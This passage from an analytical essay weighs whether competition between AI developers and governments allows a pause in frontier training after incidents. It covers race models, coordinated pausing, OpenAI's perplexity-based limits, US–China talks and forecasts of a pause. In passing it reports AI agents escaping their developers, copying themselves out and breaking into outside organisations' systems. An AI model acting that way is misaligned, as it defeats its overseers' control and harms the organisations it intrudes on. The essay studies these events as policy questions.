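A competitor deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and leaves:

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

For example, suppose the follower gets nothing, the chance of safety is 50% and the cost of deployment is 1. A competitor would deploy once V passed 2, whether the loss from a disaster, D, was 10 or 1,000. If it weighed deployment's gains and losses without worrying about a rival, it would wait until V passed 2 + D, which is 12 when D is 10. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because competitors in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The range widens as the disaster gets worse.

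He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AI race he describes, holding back protects nobody, because the rival deploys anyway.

That is also the model's most questionable assumption. In the two-developer game, it amounts to setting p to zero, in which case no harm is large enough to justify a pause. Tan explains that the RAND researchers modelled the period before a race, when both sides can still choose to cooperate, while he models a race already under way. Which result applies depends on whether competitors who are already racing could come to trust each other to hold back.

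In the model, the competitors are also evenly matched, the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both equally. Deployment is one final step, but frontier developers have so far released a series of AI models, and a company that falls a few months behind can catch up.

### How a warning shot could speed up the race

Tan's model gives a warning shot a worse effect if each competitor thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer gives itself a 50% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival only 40%. With the same deployment cost as before, and nothing for the follower, it deploys once V passes:

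(1 − 0.1D) / 0.5

If a competitor expects a disaster to cause a loss of 5, the minimum economic value at which it would deploy a system is 1. If a warning shot raises its estimate of the loss to 10, that minimum falls to 0, and it would deploy a system with no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying a riskier one. Both competitors can reason this way at once, though at most one can be right that its rival's system is riskier.

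Tan thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all justified joining the race with arguments of this kind. Amodei rejects that description of his strategy. He writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means adopting good safety practices that competitors then copy, partly because job candidates ask for them. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

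A shock can speed up a race when competitors believe they are safe themselves, but the fear of falling behind can also be enough, as it was after Sputnik.

### What would reverse the result

In Tan's model, the size of a disaster would matter again if the leader had to pay a penalty that the follower did not. He suggests that developers deposit money before deploying AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as someone who cared about both competitors, the penalty would have to be 2D, where D is the loss each competitor would suffer in the disaster. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much if the disaster were global ruin, but smaller deposits would still discourage rash deployment, especially where the likely disaster is survivable.

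Governments could also make winning less important by requiring the leader to share its gains. In the example with a disaster costing 10, the follower would need about 45% of the value:

(0.5 × 10) / (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 10) = 5/11 ≈ 0.45

Competitors who expect nearly equal shares have little reason to rush. It is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing to such a split, though two American companies might accept one if a law required it.

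Tan accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it were bad enough to make governments impose such rules. This is close to the view of people who expect a breach to open a policy window. An incident could lead to a pause by changing the law, even if competitors were no more willing to stop on their own.

### Signs that competition discouraged pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes its commitment weakest when the race is closest. Because Anthropic had already made the promise, its decision to weaken it is strong evidence that competition affects promises to pause. Anthropic can still choose to pause, however, and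 it did delay pretraining in November.

Leads at the frontier are short. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a developer stood still for six weeks while everyone else kept going, it would use up this much of its lead:

Over an American rival three months behind: 6/13 ≈ 46%

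Over China: between 6/52 ≈ 12% and 6/26 ≈ 23%

These figures overstate how much the delay set Anthropic back, because its other research continued and Lifland estimates that it lost only a few days. But they are still some evidence that competition from other American companies is a more immediate reason not to pause than competition from China. A pause that applied to all the leading American developers would remove that reason, and a short one would use up only part of the American lead over China.

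In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed that China would get ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on making AI safe. The same share of the present lead, a quarter, would be between six weeks and three months.

That is compatible with Amodei's opposition to a full pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that when Amodei worries about authoritarian states, he seems to assume that the United States, or Anthropic alone, would pause without China. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, suggest that he might still say no. If so, competition is only part of why he opposes a pause.

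China might also catch up more slowly during an American pause. *America First*, a newsletter post by mtslive, suggests that open models from other countries probably depend partly on progress at American companies, so slowing those companies would slow the other models too. Distillation, described earlier, is one form of this dependence. But the post relies on a rough estimate by one researcher, and says he may not be very confident in it. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and a short pause wouldn't take away their chips.

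OpenAI's 11-day pause in September did not lead its closest competitor, Anthropic, to change its schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause. Anthropic had surely planned the release well before, so the timing is not evidence that it took advantage of OpenAI's trouble.

Investors add to the pressure not to pause. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts four months, a six-week delay removes about a third of it. A pause that applied to every developer would do much less damage, because nobody would catch up during it.

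Many people would have a financial reason to oppose a pause. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a short delay, so investors may tolerate one, but they have not yet faced a long halt across the industry.

### Why companies paused anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 without waiting for anyone else to stop, so the prisoner's dilemma does not fully describe their situation.

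One reason is that these pauses were short and partial. In the game, continuing is worth 4 more than pausing, so the harm has to exceed 4 to justify a pause. If stopping for two weeks lowered a developer's payoff by only 0.2, expected harm just above 0.2 would justify stopping. Small incidents can therefore lead to short pauses even though the race still prevents long ones.

A developer also bears much of the harm from its own accidents. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company responsible can face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, while its rivals may benefit. This harm works like the penalty Tan proposes, rather than cancelling out as it does in his model, and it gives the company a selfish reason to fix its test environments before it continues. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

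Both reasons apply less to a long general pause. Stopping for a year would be expensive for a company, and much of the danger the pause was meant to prevent would fall on people outside the company.

The effect of safety rules on competition with China differs from that of a long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that extensive safety testing might cost a company $25 million a year, while training a model such as GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion. Testing would therefore add 0.1%, and people who worked at AI companies suggested that staff time and delay would bring the total to about 1%. This is a good argument against the claim that any safety rule would make America lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a long pause, where the main burden is the delay.

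### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Competitors could avoid the problem of pausing alone by agreeing in advance to pause together. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and the other developers would be told about the failure. They would then pause related work, and everyone would resume only after putting suitable safeguards in place.

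Under a coordinated pause scheme, when one developer finds a dangerous capability in a model, other developers also stop similar work. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, or a law. If this scheme had existed in August 2026, OpenAI's warning that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack could have stopped similar work at Anthropic, Google and Meta too.

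If a bad test result at one developer stopped its rivals too, that developer would have less reason to hide it. But the rivals would have to stop because of a problem in someone else's model, so they might press for easier tests. A company that had just fallen behind might also welcome a pause that stopped the leader. An independent auditor would help with both problems.

American competition law is another obstacle to companies agreeing on a pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build or sell better products could look like such an agreement. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public.

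Antitrust law mainly deters companies from privately agreeing to pause together, which is the arrangement they could otherwise reach fastest after an incident. The law still allows a company to pause alone, or several companies to lobby together for a law that would make them all pause. Companies might defend a narrow agreement on testing standards more easily than a promise to stop training. Congress could also remove the legal doubt by exempting safety agreements or by requiring a pause.

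### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Pachocki gives its logarithm, and a lower figure means better predictions. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a figure can be turned back into the probability that a model typically gave the correct next token:

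GPT-4: e^−0.91 ≈ 40%

A model at 0.76: e^−0.76 ≈ 47%

A model at 0.69: e^−0.69 ≈ 50%

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI began solving open mathematics problems with a model whose perplexity was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. A limit just above that range would stop developers before those abilities appeared, so a pause would not have to wait for an incident.

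The measurement is hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. For example, if two models each had a total score of 76 on the same passage, the one that divided it into 100 tokens would score 0.76 per token and the one that divided it into 130 would score 0.58. Measuring per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text, and OpenAI's own figures come from its private code.

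A developer could also get around the limit by stopping just short of it and continuing to improve its model through RL. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without any improvement in perplexity. This gap would be serious because RL was the stage OpenAI had to stop after its agent escaped in September.

Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when it would start, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes, and no other developer is known to have accepted the proposal. But OpenAI did publish its internal measurements. Pachocki said this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. Companies that know where their competitors stand have less reason to speed up out of a mistaken belief that they are behind.

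### Checking that rivals have stopped

A reliable system of verification would change both the trust a pause needs and the cost of misplaced trust. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheat quickly enough for the other side to restart. Before subtracting any harm, the cheat might then get 7 instead of 10, and the side it deceived might get 3 instead of 0. If either side's continuing still caused the shared harm H, pausing would be the better choice when:

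p > 1/H

With H at 5, a developer would need to be only 20% sure of its rival, down from 80%.

Inside the United States, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help check whether a company had really paused development. But thezvi writes that the companies are not giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. This limited access would make it harder for evaluators to confirm a pause.

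Competition is harder to manage between countries than between companies, and it gets harder towards the end of a race. Tan thinks that good monitoring could calm competitors if it showed that neither was close to AGI. If it showed that one was close, the other might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. He proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the gains.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty between the NATO countries and China might end. The treaty would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. This would slow development more than pause it, because developers could still improve their data and methods.

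A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race again, as the Soviet Union did during the nuclear test moratorium. Ending the treaty when experts agree that AI is safe would tie the length of the pause more closely to the danger, though governments might not accept the experts' judgement. Finke therefore recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely resuming development.

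Finke's proposed treaty would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, so a country outside the treaty might be able to build one just as quickly, and members would want time to stay ahead of it. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. He also assumes that no country could physically shut down another's AI development, so members would keep to the treaty mainly to protect their reputations.

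One survey of arms control and environmental treaties found that none specifies exactly when its restrictions should end for good. Governments agreed to these limits anyway, but AI companies would probably press early to know when a pause would end.

Such a system would take time to build, which is a reason to start before an incident. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed the argument in "Pacing the Frontier" and concluded that some preparation is justified, even though nobody knows how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be.

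### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

Describing the American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

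Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, listed the new rules among the sources of friction between the countries. Export controls protect the lead that would let American companies pause for a while, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American proposal to pause together.

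When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position is weaker evidence of support for a pause than it may appear, because China is behind the United States in AI and would lose less if everyone stopped, and because calling for coordination commits it to little.

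Trump and Xi's most specific agreement was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. They may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

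By early December, the two governments had announced no limits on what either country's developers could train. The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers, for example, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. But to pause development together afterwards, the governments would still have to agree on what to stop and how to check that it had stopped, while competitors in both countries were as little as a few months from catching up.

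## Candidate triggers compared, and how likely a pause is

The table compares the theft of a leading model with five other events that might bring a pause. The entries are rough judgements, based on how people responded to similar events in 2026 and in other fields.

| Trigger | How visible | How clearly AI's doing | Who would respond first | Likeliest response short of a general pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
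| Another agent break-in | In the news for days, longer if the victim is a hospital or a government | Very clear once the developer admits it | The developer and the victim | Repairs, and perhaps some weeks without certain kinds of training |
| Weight theft that becomes public | Headlines, but no disruption | Partly, as many people would blame hackers or China | The White House and intelligence agencies | Security rules for developers, sanctions, tighter chip controls |
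| AI-enabled outage of power or water | Very, for everyone who loses the service | Often unclear for weeks | The utility and the Department of Homeland Security | Better defences, many of them using AI |
| Attack with many deaths | Extremely | Fairly clear for a cyberattack, very hard to prove for a disease | The president, the armed forces and foreign leaders | Retaliation, and withdrawal of the model the attackers used |
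| AI system caught copying itself out | Hardly at all, unless the copy does damage | Very clear | The developer, then the owner of the computers it reached | A search for copies, and a halt to training at one company |
| AI that breaks common encryption | Invisible until someone uses it | Clear if the developer announces it | The National Security Agency (NSA) and large software companies | Faster upgrades, with the details kept secret |

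The most visible incidents would mostly be weak reasons to stop training, because governments could instead pursue the attackers and restrict the model they misused. An AI system copying itself out of its developer's control would be a much stronger reason, but the public would see only a company's announcement. The most persuasive incident would probably be an escaped copy causing an outage that people noticed.

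Outages are also hard to attribute quickly, and service is usually restored before investigators can determine whether AI was involved. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and months later it was still unconfirmed whether the attackers had used AI.

Some people expect a pause only after a much larger disaster. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded Gladstone AI and wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, described one to Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They expect Trump would then deal directly with Xi, since a treaty would need the Senate's approval, and would insist that China stop too. They add that nobody can yet check with confidence whether China has stopped.

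Of the disasters compared earlier, only COVID-19 killed more people than that. Even if the brothers are right, their example is a poor guide to what a two-day blackout would do.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, sets a lower threshold. He thinks lobbying Washington for a pause or an aggressive slowdown would become one of the most promising strategies after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't claim the lobbying would succeed, and "ten times as severe" is hard to interpret when the original attack killed nobody. He also recommends pressing AI companies and California to act, which doesn't depend on an incident.

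### The NSA's warning about encryption

The threat to encryption is the only trigger in the table that governments were already dealing with in December 2026. Encryption scrambles data using mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. If an AI model found a shortcut for solving them, anyone who knew it could read the data.

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. It warned that these discoveries, together with expected advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that the agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate"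 their move to stronger standards. The agency also said they should isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The NSA did not say that anyone had broken a common form of encryption. In a joint statement that day, it and two other agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the affected systems or set any deadlines, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). An official declined to say which companies had reported the weaknesses. As reported, neither statement included a request for any developer to slow down or stop training.

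A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical method that future quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, the newer kind meant to resist such computers. Anthropic said that nobody could use the method in a practical attack today.

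The response so far has been a clear example of absorption. Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, so the government had a policy ready. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other technology companies backed the NSA's advice in a joint statement that evening. Rivals that had failed for months to agree on a slowdown agreed within hours on an encryption upgrade, which doesn't set any of them back in the race.

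In June, intelligence agencies from the United States and four allies had issued a broader warning that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months away. Their response was similar. They urged governments and businesses to improve their defences, as Helen Regan reported for CNN.

Upgrading is a sensible remedy, since pausing training would not undo a discovery. But American and other officials want to complete the change by 2031, while AI models improve within months and may find further weaknesses before then. Upgrades also cannot protect data that foreign intelligence services have already copied and are storing until they can read it. Someone could therefore argue for a pause to allow time for the upgrades, though it would help much less if developers abroad kept looking for weaknesses.

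It is unclear how serious the discovery is. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing, "Yes, it's a big deal." Other experts stressed that current encryption was not broken. Voters have little to be alarmed about while the details are secret, but that could change if criminals used such a discovery to empty bank accounts.

### Estimating the chance of a government-ordered pause

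A pause here means a law or order that stops frontier training at all the leading American developers, even briefly. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 does not count, because it restricted access to finished models, and neither do OpenAI's and Anthropic's self-imposed pauses.

The expected number of pauses per year from each kind of incident is the number of such incidents per year, times the chance that one becomes public, times the chance that a public one leads to a pause. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

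| Kind of incident | Number per year | Chance it becomes public | Chance a public one leads to a pause | Pauses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a leading model's weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Agent break-in or escape | 6 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Mass harm | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to the total rate, r:

r = 0.009 + 0.024 + 0.018 = 0.051

That is about one pause every 20 years. If pauses arrive at random at this rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one is:

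1 − e^(−rT)

Over two years that gives:

1 − e^(−0.051 × 2) ≈ 0.097, or about 10%

Agent incidents account for almost half of the total chance of a pause. Each public one has only a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a pause, but there are many of them. Mass harm is by far the most likely to bring a pause when it happens, but it is so rare that it accounts for only about a third of the total. Theft, the trigger people discuss most, accounts for less than a fifth.

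### What the example shows about absorption

Now suppose that governments absorb agent incidents completely, so that no number of them ever leads to an ordered pause. The rate falls to 0.027, and the chance over two years roughly halves:

1 − e^(−0.027 × 2) ≈ 0.053, or about 5%

"Governments absorb small incidents" may mean that they almost always do so without a pause, or that they always do. The difference matters here because, with these numbers, if governments absorb 99.5% of small incidents rather than all of them, those incidents add as much to the chance of a pause as theft and mass harm together.

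The record of 2026 cannot show which is right. Counting each organisation that an agent broke into, the four companies disclosed roughly ten incidents that year, and no government ordered a general pause. If each had a 0.5% chance of causing one, the chance of getting through all ten without a pause would be:

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%

That is close to the 100% expected if every incident were absorbed without a pause. Even if the chance per incident were ten times as high, at 5%, ten incidents would pass without a pause about 60% of the time. Yet using 5% in the example would raise the two-year estimate from 10% to about 41%. The evidence so far is therefore compatible with very different answers, and it falls well short of supporting a confident claim that small incidents never matter.

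### Why accumulation breaks the calculation

The formula treats incidents as independent, so the tenth break-in is exactly as likely to bring a pause as the first, whatever happened in between. People who think the effects of incidents accumulate disagree, as do those who think the public gets used to incidents.

Suppose ten agent incidents become public over two years, and the first has a 0.5% chance of leading to a pause. If that chance stays the same for each incident, the chance that at least one of the ten leads to a pause is about 5%. If the chance rises by one percentage point with each incident, reaching 9.5% for the tenth, the total is about 40%. If people lose interest and the chance halves each time, the total is about 1%. The first incident has the same chance in all three cases, so even a perfect estimate of how governments respond to one incident would not be enough to predict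 how they will respond after ten.

One kind of incident can also change the response to another. After a summer of escapes, a senator might react more strongly to a theft, because both suggest that developers cannot control their models. In that case, the table's 0.1 for theft should rise with each agent incident. But a published theft could lower the chance of a pause after a later escape, by making officials more afraid of falling behind China.

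Incidents also don't arrive independently. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records, so several break-ins became public close together. A flaw in widely used software could also expose several developers in the same week. Such clusters matter more if the effects of incidents add up.

The method assigns zero probability to a pause after a secret theft, although officials could act on a classified briefing. It also excludes pauses that follow from rising unemployment or a test result. A real forecast would need a separate rate for pauses that don't require a public incident.

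A deeper objection is to putting numbers on such events at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that estimates of human extinction from AI present vague intuitions as if they came from a tested method. The article supports forecasting in general, and a pause is a more ordinary political event than extinction. But the third input in the table has the same weakness, since no government has yet ordered a general pause for any reason. The table's method is better for finding which assumptions a forecast depends on than for producing a number that a government should act on.

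### Published forecasts of a pause

No known forecast, prediction market or expert survey estimates how likely a government is to order a pause after a security incident. The closest ones differ in who would stop, what they would stop, or why.

Several forecasting questions concern companies. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), on Metaculus, a site where people predict events without betting money, asked whether one of the three would announce a halt to "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" by the end of 2025. On 30 June 2025, the question's 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%.

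The betting exchange Kalshi used looser wording. Under its contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, the answer is yes if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. A copy from 8 June 2026 of Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows a price that implied a 13% chance of that before 2027. About ten weeks later OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its RL training, which appears to meet the terms. Traders evidently did not expect this, but one surprise does not prove that 13% was a bad estimate.

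By October bettors thought company pauses much more likely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced a post from the betting site Polymarket on 10 October, which read "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month". Later that month, Anthropic's share filing disclosed a delay in pretraining. Whether a delayed start counts as a pause depends on how "pause" is defined, and the one-line question doesn't define it.

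An older Metaculus forecast linked a pause to a possible trigger, a language model passing a test of its ability to copy itself and survive on its own. The 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance that developers would pause training a language model because of a dangerous capability if a model passed the test before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed and no developer paused. A real escape would presumably worry people more than a test result.

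Forecasts about governments fit no better. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* resolved to no because the government had made no such commitment by 1 January 2025.

The nearest match to a general pause is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which ran to the end of 2033 and stood at 23% on 25 March 2026. The rules require a binding halt or strict limit with real enforcement. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or some of them must adopt it and commit to imposing it on the rest. If the chance were spread evenly over the whole period, 23% would correspond to about 6.5% over any two years:

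1 − 0.77^(2/7.8) ≈ 0.065

This is close to the figures in the invented example, but the similarity means little. Only nine people had traded on the question, a moratorium would count even if no incident caused it, and a pause in the United States alone would not count.

Other markets covered milder measures. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* gave a 26% chance on 9 May 2026 that a federal law or executive order would impose "at least one new AI safety requirement" on private developers that year. On 18 May, Polymarket's price for "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027" implied a 30% chance, according to Orrery (2026). A law that halted training would presumably count in both markets, so traders must have put the chance of such a law below these figures. Both figures predate the Hugging Face attack and the midterm elections.

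The summer made some sceptics reconsider. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published on 30 July in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, suggested that prediction markets could be pointing to a slowdown. It did so despite listing reasons to doubt that government would do much to delay AI, including Washington's failure to regulate social media, the money at stake, political polarisation and competition with China.

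### What would raise or lower the estimate

Some observations would make a government-ordered pause more likely:

- An agent keeps running on outside computers after its developer has tried to shut it down. This would make the next escape much harder to absorb.
- Congress requires developers to report thefts even if nobody is hurt. More thefts would then become public, or at least reach people who could act on them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress and protection for whistleblowers could win large majorities in both parties.
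- Several Republican senators support a bill that lets the government stop training as well as release. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democratic victories in November and growing public concern have already made safety legislation more likely.
- The United States and China test a way to check each other's data centres. Washington would then have less reason to fear that a pause would help only China.

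Others would make it less likely:

- Developers reach a security level that stops most government hackers, which would reduce the number of thefts.
- An agent does far more damage than the Hugging Face attack did, and the government asks only for repairs. One such case would be better evidence of absorption than ten more minor escapes.
- A Chinese company releases the world's best model. American officials would then find it much harder to justify stopping.

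A few developments could raise or lower the estimate. A year without reported escapes would be hard to interpret, for the reason Carlsmith gives. If companies keep pausing voluntarily after each incident, people may come to see a pause as normal and manageable, but governments may also conclude that they don't need to order one.

New export controls are just as ambiguous. In early December lawmakers were negotiating to add three such bills to the annual defence bill. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad, which could later help inspectors identify where large training runs were possible. Another would ban sales of the company's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which could increase both the American lead and Chinese distrust.
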